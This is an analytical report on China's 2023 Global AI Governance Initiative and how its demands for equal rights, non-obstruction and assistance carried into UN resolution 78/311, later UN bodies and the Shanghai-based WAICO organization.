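# China's Global AI Governance Initiative and the equal right to develop AI

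## What the 2023 Initiative promises

The Global AI Governance Initiative (the Initiative) is a roughly two-page policy statement on artificial intelligence (AI) that China's president, Xi Jinping, announced in Beijing on 18 October 2023. In its best-known sentence, China declares that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI. China also demands that no country block another's AI development, that poorer countries get help, and that they share in making the rules. Chinese officials treat the Initiative as the starting point of their AI diplomacy. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026) lists four steps that followed from it, including a resolution of the United Nations General Assembly and a new intergovernmental organization in Shanghai.

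Modern AI needs advanced chips, data centres, reliable electricity, data and trained people, and a few countries have most of them. According to *全球智能鸿沟的演变态势与普惠路径研究*, a Chinese think-tank report (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), about 90 per cent of the world's data centres are in North America, Europe and East Asia, and about 1 per cent are in Africa. China is one of the well-supplied countries, but by the report's figures private investors put roughly twelve times as much into AI in the United States in 2024 as in China. China can therefore speak both as a country ahead of most others and as one trying to catch up.

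### The week of the announcement

Xi spoke at the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for the partners in China's overseas infrastructure and trade programme, which was then ten years old. More than 150 countries had signed cooperation documents under the programme, according to Xi (2023), in *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development*. He devoted two sentences of the speech to AI, under the fifth of eight "major steps". He gave no sum or date for AI, though he gave figures for other items, including 350 billion yuan of new financing from each of two state banks, another 80 billion yuan for the Silk Road Fund, and 100 joint laboratories within five years.

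One day earlier, the US government had tightened its export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment bound for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) gave mainly military reasons, namely that such chips help in building AI for weapons and that AI can speed up military planning and logistics. Chinese state media immediately linked the two events. Global Times' *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) contrasted China's "open approach" with an American "blockade".

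The Initiative's complaint predates that week's rule. The Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) already opposed the "malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development", about six weeks after the United States introduced the first version of the chip controls. Huang, in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, found the same grievance in a Chinese speech to the UN Security Council in July 2023. Huang also noted that Britain was to hold its AI Safety Summit two weeks after the Initiative, and that the G7 group of rich democracies was about to resume its own talks on AI. China was responding to several years of American policy and also stating its position before these meetings.

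China's ambassador to the UN sent the text to the Secretary-General "for your reference" and asked the UN to circulate it (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). The UN did so a week later, as document A/78/565. Circulation puts a text before other governments but does not make it a decision of the General Assembly. Nobody voted on the Initiative and no other country signed it, so it is a statement of policy, not a treaty. International law lets a state bind itself by public declaration, but only where it clearly intends to, and a list that opens with "we would like to suggest" is weak evidence of that intent. The Chinese government has not made the wording firmer since, and reproduced it unchanged in *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025), a submission to a UN commission on science and technology.

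### Whose right, and to what

The official English version of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has three opening paragraphs and eleven points. It states in the fourth point that all countries, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", "should have equal rights ...".

This right belongs to countries. China invites people and companies to help with governance, and it calls for protection of personal data and safeguards against discrimination, but none of the eleven points gives a person or company a claim to AI. The phrase "human rights" does not appear; the closest phrase is "the rights and interests of humanity". So a government could keep a foreign chatbot from its own citizens without breaching the Initiative, and a start-up that lost its supply of chips would have to rely on its government to object. The words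 "social system" mean that one-party rule is not a reason to exclude a country.

It is less clear what "develop" allows a country to do. The English word could cover anything from training a leading model to adapting a free one for local clinics. For this right, the Chinese version, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, uses 发展, the ordinary word for developing an economy or an industry. Its points on military AI and on developers' duties instead use 研发, research and development. The contrast suggests a right to build up AI as a sector, broadly understood. The Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, issued nine months later, uses 开发, which is closer to creating a technology. The English versions use "develop" or "developing" throughout, without defining it.

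### Non-obstruction, assistance and voice

The demand for non-obstruction follows the sentence on rights in the fourth point. China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". It also opposes barriers and supply chain disruptions caused by "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The Initiative names no country, but Huang read the passage as aimed at American chip controls, and it is hard to read it otherwise.

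The Chinese version covers only malicious obstruction, since the word 恶意 ("malicious") appears before both "obstruct" and "cut off". The English version omits the word in both places, although the English version of the 2022 position paper included it. A government that restricts exports for an honest security reason can therefore argue that the Chinese sentence does not apply to it, but the English sentence makes no such exception. Washington gave security reasons for its restrictions in October 2023, and Beijing would need the same exception if it ever restricted exports of its own AI.

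The demand for assistance is in the last of the eleven points and is worded much more loosely. The English reads "Efforts should be made" without specifying who should make them, and the Chinese sentence has no subject either. The help should go to developing countries and close two gaps, one in AI itself and one in the capacity to govern it. The second gap matters because a country can buy AI services long before it has officials who can test them or a law that covers them.

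In the same point, China calls for more "representation and voice" for developing countries, and "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" for all countries in both AI development and governance. In an earlier point, it says decisions should rest on consensus. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, told Global Times on the day of the announcement that countries that lag behind in AI should help set the rules instead of having to follow rules made by others.

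These demands help some countries more than others. Non-obstruction only requires governments not to interfere, and China, as the main target of the chip controls, has the most to gain from it immediately. A country with an unreliable power grid and few engineers gains little from non-obstruction. It needs assistance, but the demand for assistance has the weakest wording.

Between the equal right to develop AI and the ban on obstruction, the Initiative calls for sharing AI technology. The English version asks for global collaboration to "make AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms", so that others may use, inspect and change them. The Chinese version is milder, using the verb 鼓励 ("encourage") and not mentioning the public. Still, this is the only place where the Initiative names a concrete way for technology to move from rich countries to poor ones. An editor's note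 in Huang's column called the passage awkward because China's internet regulator had recently blocked Hugging Face, the American site where developers share open models.

On the day of the announcement, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) listed opposition to exclusive groups and help for developing countries among the Initiative's "core components", but left out the sentence on equal rights, the open-source call and the passage on voice. Reporters still picked out the phrase about equal rights, and IBTimes put it in the first line of its story.

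### The intelligence divide

Chinese officials call the inequality that assistance should reduce the "intelligence divide" (智能鸿沟), a term modelled on "digital divide" (数字鸿沟). It occurs once in the Chinese text, in the last point, where the aim is to keep bridging "the intelligence divide and the gap in governance capacity" (弥合智能鸿沟和治理能力差距). The Chinese uses 鸿沟 ("chasm") for the technology and the weaker 差距 ("gap") for governance. The translators merged the two nouns, so the term is missing from the official English, where the aim is "to bridge the gap in AI and its governance capacity".

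The loss matters because Chinese diplomats came to use the term regularly. Even at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, China's delegation listed aid to developing countries and closing this divide among the Initiative's core contents (*中国代表团在禁化武组织第107届执理会第10项议题“新兴技术”下的发言*, 2024). English translations of the term still vary. Official translations since 2024 use "AI and digital divides". *Plugging the intelligence gap* (Sun and He, 2024) uses "intelligence gap", while CGTN (2024) quoted Zeng Yi, a Chinese member of the UN's advisory body on AI, warning that AI will widen the digital divide "into an intelligence divide".

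The Initiative does not define the intelligence divide, but Chinese scholars do. Fang and colleagues describe it as the third stage of the digital divide. The first stage was about whether people could get online, and the second about whether they knew how to use what they found there. The third is a systematic inequality in computing power, algorithms, data, talent, organizational capacity and rules. Lin and Jia (2024), in *How AIGC shapes the "AI divide"*, use a slightly different Chinese word and a shorter technical list (data, algorithms and computing power), and they apply it to countries, regions or individuals. The Initiative is only about countries, so its promise does not cover a divide within a country, such as between its capital and its villages.

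Fang and colleagues list export controls on chips among the obstacles to AI development, so non-obstruction would address part of the problem. But they also list weak power grids, costly finance and the shortage of training data in smaller languages, which lifting all export controls would not fix.

### Conditions and omissions

Several points set conditions on the right. Anyone supplying AI to other countries should respect those countries' sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws". The Chinese text adds that suppliers should accept the other country's legal jurisdiction (接受他国法律管辖), which would matter if a case against a Chinese company came before a foreign court. The same point opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in another country's "social systems and social order". The Chinese text specifically opposes exploiting an *advantage* in AI technology for these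 purposes, so the restriction falls on the leading powers. These clauses protect a developing country more than they limit it, and they primarily protect its government.

Other conditions are meant to limit the dangers of AI. China wants a system that tests AI by level of risk and manages it in tiers, and wants developers to make sure that AI "always remains under human control". It asks all countries, especially major ones, to show "a prudent and responsible attitude" in military matters, but the Initiative does not ban any weapons. Huang thought the passages on risk were close to what Britain, the United States and the European Union were proposing at the time, and saw some room for cooperation.

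The Initiative does not rank these points. If a government refuses to share a powerful model because it judges the model too dangerous to release, it can cite the point on risk, and the country it refused can cite the point on equal rights. The opening paragraphs call for "equal emphasis on development and security", which does not resolve the conflict.

There is also no one to settle it. China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI, but the text creates no body to hear complaints and no duty to report on progress. It has no budget, deadline or named donor. A two-page statement of principles need not include a budget, but Xi gave sums and dates elsewhere in the speech that launched this one, so brevity is not the whole explanation. The lack of figures makes the promise easy for other governments to welcome and very hard for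 China to break.

### What China wanted from it

The spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presented the Initiative as a constructive answer to worries that all countries share, and grouped it with Xi's earlier initiatives on global development, security and civilization. Sun and He argued that unfair rules would themselves widen the gap for developing countries. By July 2026, Xi was speaking of the need to prevent "new historical injustice" in AI.

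Outsiders mostly saw a bid for leadership. Huang wrote that Beijing was courting developing countries as the champion of equal access while fighting American limits on its own chip industry. SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, expected the emphasis on developing countries to benefit China economically and strengthen its lead among them. Chinese statements support this reading. *China voices to lead global AI governance* (He, 2023), a commentary from the Communist Party's newspaper, said that the announcement demonstrated "China's leading role". SESEC also recorded that, within weeks, an official of the internet regulator proposed including the Initiative in international exchanges and promoting it on every suitable occasion.

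The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, an Australian commentary on Xi's 2026 speech, called such efforts largely self-serving and warned that China's rules would ignore human and political rights. The 2023 text doesn't contain the phrase "human rights", which gives that warning some support. But self-interest is a weaker objection than it seems, because states seldom offer help that doesn't benefit them, and a country without chips or engineers may reasonably care more about the help it receives than the motives behind it. Huang, who was critical of Beijing's motives, called the story "a powerful one" and thought democracies should also give developing countries a voice.

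A better reason to doubt the promise is that Beijing may not keep it when it conflicts with something Beijing cares about more. Johanna Costigan raised such a case in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of specialists. Taiwan is building its own language model, on Taiwanese data and in traditional characters, to depend less on Chinese models, and Costigan found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the effort. The 2023 text would not oblige Beijing to support it, because the right belongs to countries and Beijing does not consider Taiwan a country.

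## How the United Nations took up the idea

Less than nine months after circulating the Initiative at the UN, China put a related text before the General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a seat. The Assembly adopted it on 1 July 2024 as resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*. In UN usage, "capacity-building" means helping a country gain the skills, equipment, data and institutions it needs to do something itself.

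The General Assembly's official record lists the resolution as "adopted without vote", which means that no member asked for one. The resolution is not legally binding, but it had more than 140 sponsors, according to *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (Lederer, 2024). *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (Bloomberg, 2024) reported that the United States was one of them. The United States therefore sponsored a Chinese text on AI less than a year after tightening its chip controls against China.

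### What the Assembly asked for

In a UN resolution, states record principles and worries in a preamble, then decide or request things in numbered operative paragraphs. Resolution 78/311 has fifteen operative paragraphs. In the first, the Assembly resolves to bridge AI and other digital divides "between and within countries". The words "within countries" go further than the Initiative, which is only about gaps between states.

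The Assembly addresses most of its requests to governments. It encourages them to include AI capacity-building in their national development plans and to help one another with training, technical assistance, joint laboratories and research. The help should come from developed countries and "those developing countries in a position to do so", so China can act as a donor and still count as a developing country. The Assembly also wants more financing for poorer countries, but it specifies no amount and points to "voluntary cooperative initiatives". Technology transfer should be "on mutually agreed terms", which means the owner of a technology can charge for it or refuse to share it.

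The Assembly mentions companies mainly in lists. It encourages the private sector, along with governments, universities and others, to cooperate on capacity-building and to remove barriers that women, people with disabilities, Indigenous peoples and rural communities face. It does not ask developers to share models or chipmakers to sell to poorer countries.

UN agencies should do research, report on progress and offer assistance tailored to each country, but "within their respective mandates and resources", which means without new money. The only task with a deadline is a report the Assembly requested from the Secretary-General, António Guterres, on the difficulties developing countries face, with recommendations. It was due for the session that opened in September 2025 and also had to be funded from existing resources.

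### What became of the three demands

Of the Initiative's ideas, assistance to developing countries carried over best into resolution 78/311. Unlike the Initiative, the resolution identifies the donors, at least as a group, and lists kinds of help. It only encourages that help, but a developing country can now cite a text that the whole Assembly accepted.

In the resolution, states consider it important to support developing countries' "effective, equitable and meaningful participation and representation" in international forums on AI. This falls short of the equal rights in governance that China called for in 2023. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told reporters that China also wanted to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI, but the operative paragraph on this point supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN only in international development cooperation.

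Very little of the Initiative's call for non-obstruction remains in the resolution, which omits the language about exclusive groups and coercive measures. In the preamble, states note with concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" could hinder AI development, but no government will admit to such actions. An operative paragraph calls on states to "lift obstacles", but the remedy it mentions is wider access to infrastructure, knowledge and skills.

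Paragraph 6 comes closest to the old demand. In it, the Assembly calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. The resolution does not define the phrase, so both governments could sponsor the paragraph without settling whether it covered China's treatment of foreign firms, as an American official could read it, or American export controls, as a Chinese official could. Lederer reports that on the day of the adoption, Fu attacked a proposed US Treasury rule restricting American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing, and said that such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment. *UNGA adopts proposal by China on AI* (Zhang, 2024), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, also uses the phrase in its opening sentence.

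The "equal rights" of 2023 also became "equal opportunities", which appears only in the preamble, in a sentence that also mentions respect for intellectual property. This wording is weaker because a country may lack an opportunity simply because it is poor, without anyone having violated its rights. Chinese diplomats have kept the stronger language for their own speeches. At a later UN event, China Daily quoted Fu on "the rights of developing countries to develop and utilize AI on an equal footing". We can't tell from the adopted text whether China proposed stronger wording and lost it in negotiation, or judged from the start that it would not pass.

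Two other changes are ones that critics might not expect in a Chinese draft. The Initiative left out human rights, but the Assembly recalls the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the first lines and requires respect for human rights in two operative paragraphs. The Initiative simply promoted open-source AI, while the Assembly encourages governments to consider both its benefits and its risks. Even so, Correa (2024), in *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building*, thought the passages on open models and the business environment crucial, and argued that open models can be essential for developing countries to build and deploy AI. Correa heads the South Centre, a think tank that developing countries set up.

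### Consensus on help, division over export controls

The United States had led an earlier resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which was also adopted without a vote, on 21 March 2024. In that resolution, too, the Assembly resolved to bridge AI and other digital divides between and within countries, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The first operative paragraph of China's draft therefore repeated a commitment the United States had already sponsored, and the draft also borrowed the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy".

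American diplomats were more concerned with how governments should control AI, including through "regulatory and governance approaches and frameworks", a phrase quoted in IISD's *UNGA steers use of safe, secure, trustworthy AI for sustainable development*. Lederer also lists protecting personal data and monitoring risks among their concerns. Fu called the two resolutions complementary, describing the American one as "more general" and the Chinese one as focused on capacity-building. Each country sponsored the other's text, though Bloomberg reports that China joined the American one only at the last minute.

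China had tried something much closer to non-obstruction in 2021 with UN General Assembly resolution 76/234, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*. In it, the Assembly recognizes an "inalienable right of all States" to take part in the exchange of equipment, materials and technology for peaceful purposes. It notes with concern that "undue restrictions on exports to developing countries" persist, and urges states not to maintain restrictions that conflict with their obligations.

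The UN General Assembly's voting record shows that the resolution passed with 78 states in favour, 53 against and 32 abstaining, so only about two-fifths of the membership supported it. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (2021) listed 27 sponsors, including Russia, Cuba, Pakistan and several African states, compared with the 140 or more that China gathered in 2024.

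UN members probably do reach consensus more easily on offering help than on criticizing export controls, but the comparison is imperfect. Resolution 76/234 is about preventing the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and does not mention AI. A government could have voted against it to protect its controls on centrifuge parts or pathogens, without thinking of chips.

China has since tied the two subjects together. In 2026 it submitted the peaceful-uses text for a fourth time, and the Assembly adopted it on 4 December, Beijing time, again by a vote. Welcoming the result, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs pointed to the rapid development of AI and the widening gap between North and South, and condemned the abuse of export controls and the building of a "technological iron curtain" (科技铁幕). Beijing thus won consensus in 2024 without giving up non-obstruction, which it pursues in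 a separate resolution where it can accept a divided vote.

A text about access for developing countries does not automatically win consensus. In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian broadcaster Vesti quoted Russia's deputy ambassador presenting it as a text for states that want a digital future without dictates from a few countries and corporations. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies. The European Union said it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process before substantive talks had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly to the procedure. Leaving out export controls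 may have been necessary for the consensus of 2024, but it was not enough by itself. China also had a willing US government and a draft that left existing UN processes alone.

### The action plan and the Group of Friends

China followed the resolution with a national plan, the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, which it announced at the Assembly's high-level meeting in September 2024. China did not need other governments to agree to the plan's contents. On 3 December 2024, China and Zambia hosted the first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, an informal group of governments at UN headquarters. Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends* describes the group as a direct follow-up to both the resolution and the plan.

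Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, wrongly says that this Group of Friends, with eighty countries and UN entities in it, tabled resolution 78/311. The group first met five months after the resolution was adopted, as the United Nations' *The first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* (2024) confirms. China had tabled the draft with a smaller core group of countries, and Basu seems to have merged the two groups. The figure of eighty is close to the attendance at the December meeting. China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation* counted representatives of more than 80 other countries there, including the United States, Britain and France, whose presence does not amount to support for China's programme.

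The mistake does not undermine Basu's larger argument that China exports AI technology to gain material power and works through the UN to make its state-centred idea of governance look legitimate. The wording of resolution 78/311 is poor evidence for that argument. Basu describes the resolution as linking AI to national sovereignty, but it does not contain the word "sovereignty" and refers repeatedly to human rights. China's later use of the resolution is better evidence. Every member state had let the resolution pass, and China then used it to promote the Initiative, which it had written alone. According to Lingua Sinica, Fu presented the Initiative at the first meeting of the Group of Friends as the foundation of the group's work.

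Basu thinks this has largely failed to persuade developing countries, and finds that they attend the seminars and buy some Chinese products without endorsing Beijing's wider programme. Attendance has held up reasonably well. The China Association for Science and Technology's *AI capacity-building event hosted by China and Zambia at UN* (2025) reported more than 70 countries at a session in May 2025. Attending requires little of a government short of engineers, and may lead to a training place.

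### A panel, a dialogue and a fund without money

Bloomberg called resolution 78/311 "largely symbolic" on the day it was adopted. The usual reply is that such resolutions give UN officials the mandate they need to act. Resolution 76/234, despite the votes against it, required the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on export restrictions. The resulting 2022 report ran to 78 pages and included submissions from the United States, Britain and the European Union.

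The UN's mandates on AI came from several sources. In the Chinese resolution, 78/311, the Assembly looked forward to the final report of Guterres's advisory body on AI. According to the United Nations, that report, published in September 2024, proposed a scientific panel, a global dialogue on governance, a capacity-development network and a Global Fund on AI, among other things. The resolution helped keep capacity-building on the agenda, but crediting it with these bodies would overstate its role.

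The General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. When it appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against, the Associated Press' *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026) reported. Washington thought the panel overstepped the UN's mandate, according to Particle's *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. American opposition had been growing for some months. In 2025 the United States voted against a resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one the year before. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation warning of a "global governance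 regime".

In the summer of 2026, Fu promised that China would work through the UN on the major questions of AI governance, China Daily (2026) reported. China is also among more than 20 countries that have nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity-building, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*.

So far, developing countries have mostly received a seat in the dialogue and a report from the panel. The dialogue first met on 6 and 7 July 2026, when it heard the panel's inaugural report. Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026) found that structural barriers to access remained. A seat has some value for governments that had no part in earlier talks among rich countries, and the panel gives them an assessment of AI that does not come from a company or a great power, but neither provides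 them with computing power.

In the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy from September 2024, member states asked UN Secretary-General Guterres for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building. He responded with the report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). According to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, the aim was to bring every country to a "minimum irreducible AI capacity". The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks the Compact, marks this milestone as completed, but it only required the report to be submitted.

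In February 2026 Guterres set a target of $3 billion for a global fund. UN News (2026) quotes him as saying this was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. In July he was still promising to present recommendations for the fund soon. The defenders of such resolutions are therefore right that they produce mandates, but so far wrong that they produce funding. EconoTimes reported that Zambia, China's partner in the Group of Friends, abstained on the Russian draft that November because nobody had secured the resources for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second dialogue.

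## Training programmes and the new organization in Shanghai

While Guterres was still looking for money, China was founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body with its headquarters in Shanghai. China says WAICO will concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, a loose political term for developing countries that has no agreed membership list. WAICO will eventually have a staff to work on the assistance the Initiative demands. By November 2026 it had 38 founding members but was not yet operating.

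### From proposal to signature

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organization on 26 July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. The conference released a policy document the same day, which the state news agency Xinhua published in full as *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This plan is different from the capacity-building plan that China took to the UN in September 2024.

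The 2025 plan opens by describing AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind". Economists use "public good" for something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be prevented from using. A published algorithm comes close to that, but time on a scarce chip and a model whose owner charges for access do not. The phrase is therefore better read as an ambition than as a description. This ambition is larger than the Initiative's, because an equal right to develop AI leaves each country to build what it can, whereas calling AI a public good implies that the countries that have it should share it.

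Xi promoted the proposed organization at the APEC summit of Pacific economies in South Korea on 1 November 2025. By June 2026 Chinese officials were stepping up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). CGTN (2026) described the project as a response to the Global South's call to bridge "the digital and intelligent divide", another English translation of the Chinese term.

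Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists among them the foreign ministers of China, Laos and Pakistan and a deputy chief of staff from the Kremlin. Kazakhstan sent a deputy prime minister who is also its minister for AI. Xi announced the new body when he opened the 2026 conference the next day and called it "an important milestone in the history of AI development", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

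Less than a year is quick for a treaty among dozens of states. The negotiators probably either worked from a Chinese draft or left the hardest questions for the organization to settle.

### What the agreement sets up

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* is the most useful outside summary of the agreement. WAICO has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can create working groups and other subsidiary bodies. Any state may join, and the Council may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organizations as observers, so a government that distrusts the project could follow its work without joining.

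SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO. The first is to build capacity through training, joint research, technological cooperation and policy exchanges. The second is to match supply with demand, which in practice means putting a government that wants AI for its farms or clinics in touch with a supplier. The third is to support the UN, partly by helping to carry out the Global Digital Compact.

The matching service may matter most to companies. China has by far the largest AI industry of any member, so many of the suppliers will be Chinese. The service can still be useful to buyers, but this blurs the line between aid and export promotion. SESEC's summary also includes the term "AI+", which the Chinese government uses at home for its policy of putting AI into every industry.

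All three demands of 2023 survive in some form. Assistance has become the organization's main task, and members get a voice through the Council. The demand for non-obstruction is less clearly present. According to SESEC, WAICO seeks an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for AI development, which is very close to a phrase in resolution 78/311 that Beijing and Washington could each interpret in their own way. The agreement also aims for developing countries to "benefit equally" from AI. This is a more modest aim than an equal right to develop AI, because a country can benefit from AI that others have built.

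SESEC does not describe how the Council votes or who pays for the Secretariat, and both affect China's influence. If each state has one vote and a majority decides, the other members can outvote China. If the Council needs consensus, China can block any decision, but so can small members such as Lesotho. Funding could matter more than either rule, because a Secretariat that depended on China, its host, for most of its budget would find it hard to pursue work that China disliked.

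### Signature and ratification

Governments became founding members by signing, but a signature commits them to little. Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's purpose. It takes on the treaty's full duties only once it has ratified and the treaty has entered into force, which normally happens after a set number of ratifications. In many countries, including Brazil, the legislature must approve a treaty of this kind before it can be ratified.

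China's legislature voted to ratify the WAICO agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called China the first country to ratify it and mentioned no other. The ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, still referred to the "process of preparing" the organization (筹建进程) and promised to work towards bringing it into operation. Press reports in July that China had "formally established" WAICO were therefore premature, because the governments had agreed to create the organization but most still had to confirm the agreement.

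### Who joined

On 30 and 31 July, eight more countries signed. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while the other six relied on diplomats already posted to Beijing (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). The table follows SESEC's list, which places Russia in Asia.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
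|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
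| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

That makes 37. The ministry's count of 38 in November adds one more country, which Guo did not name.

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. Their share of the population is closer to two-fifths, or roughly 3.3 billion of 8.2 billion people. More than 40 per cent of those 3.3 billion live in China.

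India, the world's most populous country, had not signed by the end of July, and neither had Nigeria, Egypt, Bangladesh, the Philippines or Mexico. India was the only one of the ten members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO), a security and economic group that China and Russia lead, that had not signed. Seven of the eleven countries in ASEAN, the South-East Asian bloc, had signed, but Singapore and Thailand were among the four that had not.

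The absent governments may have had different reasons. India has a border dispute with China and wants to speak for developing countries itself. Others that depend on American chips and cloud services may not want to share technical projects with Russia and Iran, which are both under heavy American sanctions. Some may be waiting to see whether WAICO does anything.

"Global South" is also an awkward label for some of the countries that did join. Russia is a permanent member of the UN Security Council with its own AI industry. Serbia is a candidate for European Union membership. Belarus is an industrialized country whose government may value WAICO more for association with the other members than for the training. Still, most of the members are developing countries, and not all of them are close partners of Beijing. Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya signed on the first day, although they have a good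 deal to lose by annoying Washington.

In May 2026, two months before the ceremony, Basu wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that developing countries had not backed China's new structures for governing AI. Taken literally, this was no longer true by the end of the summer, because thirty-six governments had signed up to a Chinese-led organization. Signing up is a clearer act of support than attending a seminar in New York.

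But China's earlier proposals drew more support. More than 140 states sponsored resolution 78/311, which required nothing further of them, while roughly a fifth of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, had signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July. Support for China's proposals has tended to shrink as they require more of states, and WAICO will require still more in ratification, dues and staff. Basu's underlying point could hold even if every signatory ratifies, since a country can join WAICO just for the training.

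### Five thousand training places

At the July conference, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 AI training places over the next five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Unlike the promises of 2023, this one has a number and a deadline, so other governments will be able to tell whether China has delivered.

The offer is small, at 1,000 places a year. If only the 36 countries that had joined China in the organization by the end of July shared them, each would get about 28 a year, or 27 after the thirty-eighth member joined. But the offer is to developing countries in general, and if the places were spread across the Group of 77, which has more than 130 members, each country would get seven or eight a year. China itself had over 6,200 AI companies in 2025 by Xinhua's count, more than the 5,000 places it is offering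 over five years.

The value of 28 places depends on who gets them and what they are for. Lesotho has a little over two million people, and a few dozen trained officials could staff its first AI policy office. In Indonesia, with about 280 million people, the same number would be a small fraction of a single ministry's staff. Training on this scale is much better suited to closing the gap in governing AI than the gap in developing it. A small team can draft a law or check a supplier's claims, but it cannot make up for a missing data centre. Engineers who come home to a country without computing power may well leave again.

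A "place" could also mean anything from a two-week seminar to a two-year degree, and both would count equally towards the total. Enrolment figures and the workshop attendance that China reports do not show what people learned. To find out whether the courses narrow the intelligence divide, someone would have to follow the trainees for several years and see whether they still work on AI in their own countries, and whether their governments do anything they could not do before.

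China also works through regional groups. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces commitments by SCO members to encourage investment in AI, partly through the group's association of banks. Investment can fund the data centres and power lines that training courses do not provide. But members will support one another's projects only "on a voluntary basis", much as the UN's resolutions leave funding to donors' discretion.

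### Inside or outside the UN

China Economic Review, following the Chinese business magazine Caixin, described WAICO as a push to shape the governance of technology "outside the United Nations system". This is legally correct, since WAICO is an independent organization with its own members and Council. Its agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but that does not put the organization under the General Assembly's authority.

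The description is uncomfortable for Beijing because the Initiative had called for the UN to host the talks on any such institution. China then proposed one itself, and governments signed the agreement in Shanghai nine days after the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance ended. A foreign ministry with two or three people who understand AI will struggle to send them to both the UN and Shanghai meetings.

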